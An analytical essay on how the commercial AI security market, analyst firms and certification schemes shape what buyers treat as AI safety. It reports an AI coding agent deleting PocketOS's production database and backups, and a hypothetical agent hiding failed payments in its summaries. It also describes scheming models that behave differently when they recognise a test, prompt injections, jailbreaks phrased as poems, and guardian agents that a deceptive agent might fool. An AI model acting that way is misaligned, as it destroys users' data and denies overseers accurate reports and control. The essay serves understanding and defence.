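# How the commercial AI security market shapes what counts as safety

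## AI safety, AI security and the products sold under both names

In the AI security market, companies buy software, tests, certificates and advice so that they can use AI without coming to harm. The sellers range from established technology firms such as Cisco to start-ups. The buyer is usually a company's chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting its computers and data. Sellers often use "safety" and "security" together, and a company that has bought one may believe it has bought both.

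AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, including harm that arises from the system's own behaviour with no attacker involved. AI security means protecting AI systems, and the data and tools they can reach, against attack, theft and misuse. (Some people also use "AI security" for the use of AI to find holes in ordinary software, or for the efforts of leading AI developers to stop foreign states from stealing their models. Most companies are shopping for neither.)

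### Secure but unsafe, safe but insecure

In April 2026 PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database in nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* summarises a post on X in which the founder, Jeremy Crane, described the loss. Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database with a single command, and the systems of the cloud provider, Railway, let that command wipe the backups too. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the deletion to a misreading of a routine task and reports a 30-hour outage. Nobody had broken in, so even perfect defences against intruders would not have prevented the loss.

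An AI assistant can serve its users well and still have a serious security flaw. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, had one, nicknamed EchoLeak, until Microsoft patched it in 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could have used the flaw to make Copilot send out sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

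*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses an example from communications engineering to explain why the two problems need different tools. When Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, she attaches a checksum, a number computed from the message, and Bob recomputes it to find out whether noise has changed anything. The checksum gives no protection against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and can compute a fresh checksum for the altered text. Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against Eve. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers can estimate from past records how often an accident will happen, but that such estimates mean little once an attacker is involved. An attacker may be able to trigger a fault every time, even if it occurs by chance only once in a million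 uses.

### Agents, prompt injections, guardrails and deceptive models

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools as well as answering questions. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes how a wrapper program sends the user's request to the model along with a list of available tools. If the model's reply names a tool, the wrapper runs it and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model replies with an ordinary answer. An agent that books meetings would first call a tool that checks calendars, then one that sends invitations. Because tool calls are model output, the kind of error that makes a chatbot write a wrong sentence can make an agent delete its user's database.

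A prompt injection is text planted in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives the user's instructions and the material to be processed as one stream of text, and the markers between them do not reliably keep them apart. Rescorla mentions 18 papers on a preprint site that contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to give a positive review. Text planted in an email might make an AI agent forward the rest of the mailbox. Researchers have proposed many defences and broken many of them, and Rescorla sees reasons to think a robust one may be infeasible with current designs.

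A guardrail is a filter or rule that checks what enters or leaves a model and blocks what breaks a policy. It may use AI, but it is separate from the model, so a company can put one around a model it did not build and cannot inspect. That makes guardrails convenient to sell. They also miss some forbidden requests, because people can phrase the same request in endless ways. Researchers have gotten various models to comply with such requests by rewriting them as poems.

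A deceptive model misleads its users or developers in pursuit of an aim they did not intend. A chatbot that invents a fact need not have any such aim. The form of deception that researchers test for most is scheming, which means covertly pursuing an unintended aim while appearing to comply. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research that over 100 experts helped to guide, says scheming is hard to catch partly because models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use. Their good conduct in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it was of how they will behave in use.

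### Where safety ends and security begins

Scholars disagree on the boundary between AI safety and AI security. Lin and colleagues distinguish them by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. They want a sharp line so that funders, regulators and engineers can match the remedy to the cause. *For Policy's Sake*, an essay on regulation, also supports this distinction but acknowledges that the two overlap. For example, an attack that stops a self-driving car from recognising pedestrians is a security failure that leads to a safety failure.

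Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and they limit security to resistance against technical interference. They would therefore class a fraudster's use of a chatbot to write scam letters as a safety problem, while Lin and colleagues would class it as a security problem. Qi and colleagues define safety work as protecting the world from the system and security work as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. They also found that some researchers treat security problems as part of safety, while at least one writer from the security side treats safety problems as part of security.

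Rescorla calls the lines between AI safety and AI security "somewhat blurry" and doubts that they can be made clean. By convention, safety covers harm from innocent input and security covers harm from malicious input. But someone who asks a chatbot for something its designers meant to prevent, without knowing about the limit, is hardly an attacker. Neither is someone who gets a needless refusal and tries again by pleading that they will lose their job, though an attacker would use the same trick. He thinks both kinds of failure happen because nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave on new input.

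The distinction by intent still seems the most useful for choosing tools, as the case of Alice and Eve suggests, but it works least well for deceptive models. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety, reasonably, since no malicious person need be involved. Yet a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test is more like Eve than like noise on the line, and an ordinary test is about as little use against it as a checksum is against Eve. Methods for handling this safety problem therefore have to come largely from security. A company that divides its budget and staff by intent could easily leave nobody responsible for it.

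Definitions also affect which research gets funded. Qi and colleagues point to a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that excluded research on securing those systems against adversaries, while DARPA, a defence agency, funded such research separately. They worry that academics will campaign for "AI safety" rules, meaning to include security, and that policymakers will read the phrase narrowly and leave security out. In the commercial market, the opposite mistake looks more likely, which is to treat a security product as a safety product.

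Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, give an example of how that can happen without anyone intending it. They define AI safety broadly, as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and "in alignment with human values". But when they turn the definition into something a security team can use, it loses most of its breadth and becomes a list of 25 categories of harmful content. The other half of the framework lists technical threats under 19 objectives an attacker might have. The PocketOS deletion was neither an attack nor harmful content, so it has no obvious place in either half. Their definition of security does include accountability, and they want agents' actions to stay auditable and controllable, which would help with a runaway agent.

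### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a travel insurer wants an AI agent to read customers' emails, look up their policies and pay small claims. The steps in this example are ordinary. The insurer pays an AI developer to use its model, usually by volume, and may also pay a software firm to build the agent around it. The CISO has to approve the project.

The CISO starts with a report from an analyst firm, such as Gartner or KuppingerCole, that defines technology markets and compares the vendors in them. The insurer pays for a subscription to the firm's research and advice. Vendors may also pay the firm, either for advice or for the right to distribute a flattering report. The CISO comes away with a shortlist and a product category, meaning a named class of products that buyers budget for and compare with one another.

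The procurement checklist comes next. It lists the questions a vendor must answer or the requirements it must meet before a sale. The CISO's salaried staff or a paid consultant writes it, and borrowing from the analyst report, a public list of threats and last year's questionnaire is quicker than starting afresh. The vendor pays its sales engineers to answer. Even honest, complete answers may cover only what the insurer thought to include.

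The insurer then picks a guardrail product and pays the vendor an annual fee to block attacks, stop leaks of customer data and keep a log. Some months later, a corporate client or a regulator wants assurance, so the insurer pays an auditor. Bengio and colleagues define an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system conforms to relevant standards, policies or procedures. If those documents don't cover harm that the agent causes unprompted, a clean audit doesn't show whether the agent might cause it.

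How well the purchase protects the insurer would depend on the mishap. Everyone in this chain has been paid to think about an email with hidden instructions to pay a false claim. If the agent instead misreads a rule and cancels several hundred policies, the purchase may or may not help. Rescorla describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do, advice that holds with or without an attacker. A product that caps the agent's permissions would therefore give the insurer some safety as well as security. The agent might also conceal failed payments in its weekly summary because its training rewarded good summaries. Nobody in the chain has been paid to look for that, unless the CISO put it on the list.

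All of this can happen with everyone acting in good faith. The CISO may well be right that prompt injection is more likely to cause a loss this year, and it is hard to blame a vendor for selling an available remedy.

### Two claims about the market

Critics of the market may be making either of two claims, and evidence for one does little to support the other. The framing claim is that the market determines which risks buyers recognise. A CISO comes to understand safe AI as whatever analysts name, vendors sell and auditors check. The crowding-out claim is that this also reduces work on harder problems, especially deceptive models.

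Timing would be a good test of the framing claim. If buyers start to worry about a risk only after a product category for it appears, and if they overlook well-documented harms that no product addresses, the market is probably shaping their view. The claim would be weaker if buyers were demanding protection that no vendor yet offered, or if incidents, laws and published research raised buyers' concerns before vendors responded. A match between what vendors sell and what buyers fear doesn't settle the question, because vendors also study what buyers already fear.

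Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells what it describes as an AI security platform, so here a security vendor is drawing attention to a safety problem, which is evidence against any strong version of the framing claim. But Cyera also sells a product called Agent Guardian, which is consistent with a weaker version of the claim, that buyers hear about a risk once somebody has a remedy to sell. Deciding between the two versions would require knowing whether customers were asking about such accidents before the product existed.

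Crowding out occurs when paid work on one problem reduces the effort spent on another. It is harder to establish because it requires estimating how much effort the second problem would otherwise have received. Work on deceptive models receives a small share of spending, but this does not prove crowding out, since it might have received as little, or less, without the market. Better evidence would be researchers leaving work on deception for guardrail companies and not being replaced, or funders withdrawing because they believe industry is handling the problem. A developer moving its own safety staff onto items from customers' questionnaires would also count.

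Signs that the market enlarges the total effort would count against the claim. Revenue from security products might pay for research on deception, a monitoring tool built to catch attackers might also catch a scheming model, and engineers who came for the salaries might stay to work on the harder problem. A boom in one area has to draw skilled people and money away from others if their supply is roughly fixed, but not if it grows with demand.

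Either claim could also be true without the other. Vendors might completely shape buyers' views without changing the work of people who study deceptive models, whose salaries come from other sources. Security companies might also outbid research groups for the same few engineers even if buyers understood every risk.

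## Security seals and products whose quality buyers could not see

Companies have had trouble telling good security products from bad ones for decades, since long before any of those products dealt with AI. A CISO who buys a firewall can see its price, features and brand, but usually not whether it will stop next year's attackers. Economists call it an information asymmetry when the seller knows a product's quality and the buyer does not. There have been several attempts to fix this problem in cybersecurity.

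### The market for lemons

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to explain how bad products can drive out good ones. People who have owned a car for a while know whether it is a "lemon" (American slang for a bad car), but buyers can't tell. Good and bad cars therefore have to sell at the same price, which is too low for the owner of a good car to want to sell.

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied the idea to security in 2001. His *Why Information Security is Hard* describes a market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000, which only the owners of lemons accept. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000 and nobody sells a good car. Anderson thought this explained why security engineers complain so often about the products they have to use, even where many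 vendors compete.

Adding production costs to the example shows when good products can survive. Suppose a good security product is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 80 to make, while a weak one is worth 40 and costs 20. Both are worth making, since each yields 20 more in value than it costs. If half of all products are good and buyers can't tell which, a product is worth 70 on average, so buyers will pay at most 70. Good vendors would lose 10 on every sale, so they leave. Buyers then realise that only weak products remain and pay at most 40. They no longer overpay, but they can't buy the good product, even though many would gladly have paid its full cost.

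More generally, if a share *q* of the products is good, buyers pay at most 100*q* + 40(1 − *q*), or 40 + 60*q*. Good vendors need at least 80, so they stay only if *q* is at least two thirds.

| Share of good products | Most that buyers will pay | Good vendor's profit | Weak vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 70 | −10 | 50 |
| Two thirds | 80 | 0 | 60 |
| Four fifths | 88 | 8 | 68 |

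Even a market with mostly good products is unstable. When four fifths of the products are good, a weak product earns more than eight times the profit of a good one, so more vendors enter with weak products until the share of good ones falls below two thirds.

An imperfect test could prevent the collapse. Suppose half of all products are good, and a free test passes every good product along with some of the weak ones. If at most half of the weak ones pass, good products will make up at least two thirds of those that pass. A test that every product passes is useless, because buyers go back to paying 70.

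Akerlof expected some such markets to survive because guarantees, brand names, licensing and certification would develop to reassure buyers. Anderson was doubtful about brand names in security. He observed that managers often knowingly buy poor products from famous vendors, because that choice is the least likely to get them fired if something goes wrong.

### When the seller does not know either

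According to Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, a vendor of security software may not know how well its product works, whereas the owner of a used car has at least driven it. His example is a burglar alarm. Its owner can check that it beeps, but to find out whether it reduces burglaries, the owner would have to test it against a burglar, and a hired burglar might be incompetent, untypical or dishonest about the result. The manufacturer has the same difficulty. Real burglars also look for ways around whatever alarms people have, so the result of one break-in is a poor guide to the next.

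Grigg sorts markets by who has the information. In a market for lemons, only the seller knows the quality of the goods. In insurance, customers know more about their own risks than the insurer does. Grigg puts security in a class where neither side knows enough to make a rational decision, and he calls the goods in that class silver bullets.

Grigg thinks that when buyers can't judge quality, they choose security products mostly out of fear of blame. A company that suffers a breach loses whatever the thieves took, and the publicity may cost it more. Its competitors try to protect themselves by pointing to something the victim lacked. If three banks each have a different security product, then after a breach at any of them, the other two can blame the victim for not having theirs. If all three products together cost less than the blame would, each bank buys all three, and the industry calls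 the resulting collection "best practices". After that, no bank gains by dropping a product. A bank that proposes a fourth, better product threatens the others with a new expense, and they may find it cheaper to ridicule the idea.

Grigg's argument is close to the framing claim, but it gives vendors a smaller role. He describes buyers who copy each other, so a product may join the standard set partly by luck. He admits that his evidence on what sellers know is anecdotal.

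The disagreement with Anderson affects the choice of remedy. If vendors know how good their products are, making them pay for failures should get them to disclose the quality or improve it, but if they don't know, somebody has to produce that information first. In Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), Grigg cited research that Microsoft and the security company RSA had commissioned from Forrester. Nearly every company rated its own controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. Grigg conceded that this finding doesn't help decide between the two theories, because it concerns only what buyers know.

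Each is probably right about part of the problem. A vendor knows whether it skipped a review or shipped a half-finished feature, but not what attackers will invent. AI products look closer to Grigg's description, given Rescorla's view that nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave on new input. A guardrail vendor can count the attacks its product blocks in its own tests, but can only estimate how it will do against others.

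### What buyers said in 2020

Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) draws on the consultant Joseph Hubback's interviews with more than 100 people about whether security products work. About half were CISOs, and the others included vendors, executives, testers and officials. Ninety per cent saw a problem with how well the technology works. One CISO described buying a product and then having to "cross our fingers and hope the technology will work". When Hubback asked how organisations judge effectiveness, nobody referred to a common definition, and almost everyone needed a couple of minutes to think.

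One chief technology officer estimated that 80% of organisations don't really investigate whether a tool works, because they only want to meet a compliance requirement. He or she estimated that another 19% ask questions and check logs, and 1% run a full set of tests. These figures are guesses, but other interviewees broadly agreed with them. They are believable because testing is expensive. A CISO in telecommunications said that each detailed set of tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. More than half of the CISOs mentioned, unprompted, that they relied on advice from peers. If the guesses are roughly right, most of those peers had not tested the product either.

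When buyers cannot see a product's quality, a vendor may earn more by persuading them than by improving the product. Debate Security reproduces a 2018 tally in which six large security firms spent 41% of their revenue on sales and marketing, compared with 17% at Microsoft. One CISO said that newer products typically arrived 60–70% complete and customers had to finish developing them.

The interviews are better evidence of distrust than of bad products, since Hubback did not test any products. Garrison Technology, a security vendor, paid for his time. The report attributes the problem to information asymmetry, and every interviewee who saw a problem agreed, but only after Hubback had suggested that explanation. eSecurity Planet's *Most Security Product Buyers Aren’t Getting Promised Results*, an account of a later conference panel, applies the report's headline 90% figure to security buyers,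 although the original sample also included vendors and officials.

Several of the answers fit Grigg's theory at least as well as Akerlof's. A chairman in financial services said boards want to be "in the pack" on security and see no need to be innovative. A banking CISO said regulators are satisfied if a bank buys the industry-standard products. One vendor had to look up which certificates the company held.

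About two thirds of the interviewees wanted independent, transparent testing of products. The difficulty is that somebody has to pay the tester.

### Seals that the seller pays for

Anderson had already argued that who pays for a security evaluation matters a great deal. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for evaluating secure computer systems, the government both carried out the evaluations and relied on the results. A later European scheme made the vendor pay a commercial laboratory, and the international Common Criteria kept that arrangement. Vendors could shop around for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. The authorities could threaten to withdraw a laboratory's licence, but Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found this approach unsatisfactory in all of them. In a 2007 paper with Tyler Moore, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross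 Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), he wrote that some schemes approve products "less secure than random ones".

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested a similar suspicion about trust seals, the badges that websites display to show that some organisation vouches for them. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged sites up to $7,999 a year. Edelman took about half a million of the most popular websites and looked up how each had done in automated tests by a company called SiteAdvisor. Its software gave a fresh email address to each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each download on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and disclosed it.)

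A seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman found the opposite for TRUSTe's seal. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had it, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. Of the sites with the seal, 94.6% were trustworthy, compared with 97.5% of those without it, so visitors who felt safer on seeing the seal were mistaken. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

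Economists call this pattern adverse selection. Untrustworthy sites have a lot to gain from a badge, and TRUSTe had little reason to turn them away. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* points out that a certifier that charges for each certificate earns nothing by rejecting an applicant. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

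The membership also seems to have worsened over time. None of the 28 sites that had the seal in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 did. Edelman had no test results from the 1990s, so he judged earlier members by their later behaviour. He argues that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and that less respectable sites could profit from it until the public noticed the change.

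TRUSTe disputed the findings when Edelman first published them. It said two of the four bad sites he had named were no longer in the programme and a third had been on its list by mistake. It also said SiteAdvisor sometimes errs on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. Such errors would not by themselves explain the gap, since SiteAdvisor also rated the sites without seals.

TRUSTe had a stronger argument when it said that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies and complaints, and did not restrict spyware or the number of emails a site could send. Edelman replied that users treat the seal as a general sign of good conduct. If so, even an honest and careful privacy certifier would have misled them about spyware. A company that takes a security certificate as proof that its AI agent is safe would make the same kind of mistake.

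Edelman also looked at BBBOnLine, a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau, which required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites (about 1%) failed the tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference was not statistically significant, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, his estimate for BBBOnLine turned negative, though not significantly. This is weak evidence that strict certification works. The evidence that it is hard to sell is better, since the Bureau reported only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

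### The accusations against Delve

Business customers often require a SOC 2 report, an auditor's assessment of a company's internal controls over matters such as security, availability and privacy. Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sold software that promised to speed up the process of getting one. In a 2026 dispute, DeepDelver, an anonymous writer whom The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, describes as a former client, accused the company of faking much of that process. *Delve - Fake Compliance as a Service* alleges that the company gave customers invented evidence of board meetings and tests, produced identical reports for all of them, and used auditors who approved whatever it sent.

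Delve denies fraud. It says the reports resemble each other because they use standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Villpress reports that the chief executive, Karun Kaushik, admitted the company "grew too fast and fell short", but blamed a targeted cyberattack and said the writer's data had been manipulated or taken out of context. Delve offered its customers new audits.

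Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, ended the relationship. Delve's chief operating officer confirmed the split, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. Several customers also announced that they were moving to competitors. Investors and customers have their own reputations to protect, so these departures don't prove the accusations. The coverage from March and April 2026 shows only that the dispute was serious.

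The incentives in the case resemble those at TRUSTe. A start-up that needs a SOC 2 report to win a customer wants it quickly and pays for it, while the customer who relies on it usually pays nothing and sees only the result. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies may be liable if certificates they relied on turn out to be flawed. Even a careful SOC 2 report covers how a vendor runs its business, not how well its product stops attacks. Certificates made for AI raise the same question about what they cover.

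### Tests and rules that helped

Outside pressure has sometimes improved security. Anderson gives the example of disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks there grew careless. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. The countries surely differed in other ways too, but the result fits the idea that people protect a system better when its failures cost them money.

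The payment-card industry used contracts to similar effect. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks introduced a common security standard, PCI DSS, in 2004 and required businesses that handle card data to follow it. For example, a shop may not keep a card's security code after a payment goes through, so a thief who later breaks into its systems should not find it. Businesses that ignore the rules risk fines and can lose the right to take cards, which gave many shops a strong reason to adopt precautions they might otherwise have put off. The amount of fraud the standard prevented is hard to estimate because there is no comparable group of shops without it.

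The American retailer Target said that assessors had certified it as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013. Before the end of that year, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from it. Card-industry officials have responded to breaches by saying that no breached company had been fully compliant at the time. That may be true, since a company can pass an inspection and fall out of compliance a week later. But treating every breach as proof of non-compliance makes it impossible to use breaches as evidence that the standard is inadequate.

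Antivirus testing comes closer to what Hubback's interviewees wanted. Laboratories such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives can run competing products against the same malicious programs and publish the scores, because malicious programs are files that a laboratory can collect and run again. In late 2012 AV-TEST refused to certify Microsoft's free antivirus program. By 2018 the program built into Windows was getting full marks for protection. The bad result may not have caused the improvement, but the published scores let buyers see when the product got better.

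Vendors have tried to get around these tests or stop them. In 2015 three testing organisations withdrew their awards from the Chinese company Qihoo 360. It had submitted products that used another company's detection engine, while most of its customers had versions that used Qihoo's own. In 2017 CrowdStrike, a security vendor, went to court to stop NSS Labs from publishing a test of its product. Debate Security cites that dispute as an example of how bad relations between vendors and testers can get.

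Testers of AI may face a new form of Qihoo's trick. A laboratory can test a guardrail against known prompt injections much as it tests antivirus software against viruses. But a deceptive model could behave differently in the test and in use even if the two versions were identical. People at Qihoo had to make the submitted product different from the one on sale, and testers could find the difference by comparing the two.

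Laws have helped too, partly by producing information that neither buyers nor sellers had. Forty per cent of the CISOs in Hubback's interviews raised the need for regulation unprompted. Interviewees mostly cited the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as proof that regulation can work. One expert said it had forced a clean-up of data that had gone untouched for more than 20 years.

Grigg's favourite example is a 2002 California law that made companies notify people whose identity data they had lost. Until then, companies had mostly kept breaches quiet. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed a large one, its share price fell, and a wave of similar admissions followed within the month. Grigg thinks such breaches had been normal all along and only the disclosure was new. If he is right, many companies learned how common this risk was from disclosures required by law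 rather than from a vendor, which counts against a strong version of the framing claim.

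## Two analyst firms decide what an AI security product must do

A CISO who cannot afford to test ten security products can pay an analyst firm to compare them. Before analysts can compare products, they must name a product category and define what a product must do to belong to it. Gartner, an American company, is the largest analyst firm. KuppingerCole, a much smaller European firm, specialises in security and digital identity. According to Pollock and Williams's *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, the business began in the 1970s with a small group of mostly North American firms and grew into a $6 billion industry of several hundred firms.

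### From clients' questions to a product category

A product category usually begins with the questions clients ask when they book calls with an analyst. An analyst who hears the same worry from thirty companies has a good reason to write about it. The analyst names the problem, defines the products that address it, lists the features they need and mentions some vendors. Clients copy the features into their tender documents. A vendor whose product lacks one of them may lose the sale, so its product managers add the feature to next year's plan. By the time the analyst next reviews the market, most of the products have it.

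Security information and event management (SIEM) is an older example. In the early 2000s, companies generally bought one kind of tool to store security logs and produce reports for auditors, and another to watch events as they happened. In 2005 two Gartner analysts, Mark Nicolett and Amrit Williams, combined the two names into one. A vendor that sold only one kind of tool now had an incomplete product, even though its software hadn't changed. The term is still in use twenty years later, and KuppingerCole's list of what an AI security product must do includes working with the customer's SIEM.

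Neil Pollock of the University of Edinburgh Business School, who spent several years studying industry analysts, argues in *Why IT Vendors Should Take Industry Analysts (More) Seriously* (2012) that they have the authority to shape whole fields of technology, often by proposing names and definitions for new trends. He sees both good and bad consequences, including that analysts stifle novelty. A shared name helps buyers compare products and ask for a budget. But a start-up whose product does something the definition leaves out has to explain to each buyer why it deserves money set aside for something else.

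Pollock and Williams, in *The Business of Expectations*, call analyst firms "promissory organisations" because they make a living from producing and selling knowledge about the future. Their forecasts can help bring about what they predict. If Gartner expects half of all large companies to own a certain product by 2028, a CISO who hasn't bought one may have to explain why to the board. Grigg described similar behaviour among banks, which bought what other banks had in order to avoid blame. From Gartner's forecasts, buyers can also learn what others are expected to buy next.

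*Appendix Research Design and Methods* describes fieldwork among people who manage relations with analysts. At the gatherings it covers, these people negotiated with analysts and the analysts' clients over how to frame and judge new technologies. A category may therefore already include much of what vendors wanted.

Vendors still feel bound by the analysts' categories. Onyx Security's *AI TRiSM* (2026), a glossary entry about one of Gartner's categories, says the category's name is the term buyers use "when their analyst framed the question for them", and that buyers evaluate vendors against the category whatever the vendors call their own products. Onyx Security sells such products, so it has presumably seen this happen, though it gives no figures.

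### Gartner's three names

Gartner's broadest category for this market is AI trust, risk and security management (AI TRiSM). Gartner's *Tackling Trust, Risk and Security in AI Models* defines it as ensuring governance, trustworthiness, fairness, reliability, robustness, efficacy and data protection. The two primary risks Gartner names are that a company's AI exposes sensitive data and that it produces inaccurate, illegal, invented or otherwise unwanted results that harm the people who rely on them. Neither risk requires an attacker, and a model that lies to its users would fit under the second.

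Gartner's 2025 guide to this market also covered more than attacks. According to Mindgard's *Gartner AI TRiSM Market Guide* (2025), a vendor's summary, Gartner found that hacks of companies' AI systems were still uncommon, while harmful chatbots and oversharing of data inside companies were frequent. Products had to provide an inventory of a company's AI systems, a map of the data they use, continuous evaluation, and inspection of what the systems do while running. Monitaur's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)*, a page where another vendor offers the guide for free, lists safety among the aims these products support.

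Even a well-known category such as AI TRiSM can be defined in different ways. Gartner's 2025 guide divides it into four layers, two new to AI and two based on older technology. Onyx Security's glossary, updated in August 2026, lists four pillars: explainability, management of models in operation, application security and privacy. A buyer and a vendor could therefore agree that a product must cover AI TRiSM but have different requirements in mind.

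The second name, "AI security platforms", is narrower. Gartner (2025) put it on its October 2025 list of top technology trends for 2026. These products give a company one place to secure both the AI applications it buys and those it builds. Gartner gave prompt injection, data leakage and rogue agent actions as examples of the risks. It predicted that more than half of enterprises would use such a platform by 2028.

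Gartner (2026) said a June 2026 conference session on the same category would cover five risks: data leakage, prompt injection, "topic abuse" (using a company's chatbot for things it is not meant to discuss), jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) and leaks of the developer's standing instructions to the model. Rogue agents were not on the list. The session summary is only a few lines long and was not presented as complete, so the omission may mean little. But all five risks concern either what people type into an AI system or what information comes out of it, so a CISO who learned about the category from this summary would have no reason to consider harmful actions by agents, such as deleting a database.

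Gartner's third name, guardian agents, covers that case much better. In June 2025 Gartner (2025) described them as AI-based technologies that support "trustworthy and secure interactions with AI". Some would review what an AI system writes, some would monitor agents' actions, and others would block or change those actions. The threats Gartner listed included stolen credentials and fake websites, but also agents that depart from their intended behaviour because of internal flaws. In *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, Gartner goes further and expects mature guardian agents to "detect and shut down rogue AI".

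In February 2026 Gartner published its first market guide for guardian agents. Gartner uses market guides for young markets, to define the market and give examples of vendors without ranking them. According to a summary in The Hacker News by Orchid Security, a vendor, the guide defines guardian agents as ones that "supervise AI agents, helping ensure agent actions align with goals and boundaries". Vendors must let customers see and trace what each agent does, get continuing assurance that agents remain secure and compliant, and inspect agents' actions as they happen so that the product can stop the wrong ones.

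*Guardian Agent*, a page in an unsigned wiki on AI security, gives more detail about the last of these areas. One required feature, agent alignment, compares an agent's actions and outputs with its defined goals and the company's policies. The guardian applies fixed rules first because they take little compute, then checks for statistical anomalies, and has another AI model judge any cases that are still unclear. A rule that no agent may delete a production database without a person's approval could have saved PocketOS's database, if the agent's command had to pass through the guardian.

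DTEX's *Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026), another vendor's summary of the guide, quotes it as saying that AI agents "simply can't be trusted to follow instructions as intended". Gartner also predicts that through 2028 at least 80% of unauthorised transactions by AI agents will result from breaches of internal policy rather than malicious attacks. Its 2025 guide made nearly the same prediction, with the same percentage, for AI transactions in general through 2026. The figure combines employees who share too much, employees who use AI for forbidden purposes and AI systems that misbehave, so the misbehaving systems could account for most of it or almost none.

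These predictions count against a strong version of the framing claim, because Gartner, the most influential firm in the market, has been telling buyers for some time that attackers are not their main problem. The weaker version, in which buyers hear about a risk once there is something to buy, has more support. Gartner was using the name "guardian agents" by October 2024. In May 2025 it polled 147 technology executives, and only 28% said they had deployed any AI agents. When the guide came out in February 2026, most guardian agents were still prototypes or pilots. Early adopters may well have been asking Gartner about runaway agents, but many other companies must have heard about guardian agents before they had deployed any AI agents of their own.

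Agent alignment is the part of these definitions that comes closest to dealing with deceptive models. It would work best where the guardian can check independently what the agent did. If an agent reports that it has backed up the files, a guardian with access to the storage system can check, but if the agent explains why it chose one supplier over another, the guardian may have nothing to compare the explanation with. The guardian is also an AI system, and if it runs on the same model as the agent, it may make the same mistakes. Gartner tells buyers to guard the guardians too, and the wiki lists five controls it suggests: limiting a guardian's permissions, filtering its inputs and outputs, restricting its actions, monitoring how often it intervenes and keeping logs. These should reduce the harm from a bad guardian, but they deal less directly with a guardian that an agent has fooled.

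### How vendors retell the guide

Most people learn about Gartner's categories from vendors, because Gartner reserves the full guides for paying clients and vendors hand out copies as advertising. Each vendor interprets the guides to fit what it sells. Orchid Security, which sells identity management, uses the guardian agent guide to warn about forgotten accounts and passwords that agents might exploit. DTEX, which watches for threats from a company's own staff, interprets the 80% prediction as a new form of insider risk. AgilePoint's *Market Guide for Guardian Agents* attributes the same 80% to "internal policy failures", which the company's governance software is presumably meant to fix.

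Vendors choose their statistics the same way. Orchid Security's article opens with a survey in which nearly 70% of enterprises already ran AI agents in production. The guide used a Gartner survey of 2,501 executives, 17% of whom had deployed agents, according to *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, another page of the same wiki. Both figures could be accurate, since the surveys asked different people and the first counted any system that can "answer and act", but the higher figure makes buyers feel further behind.

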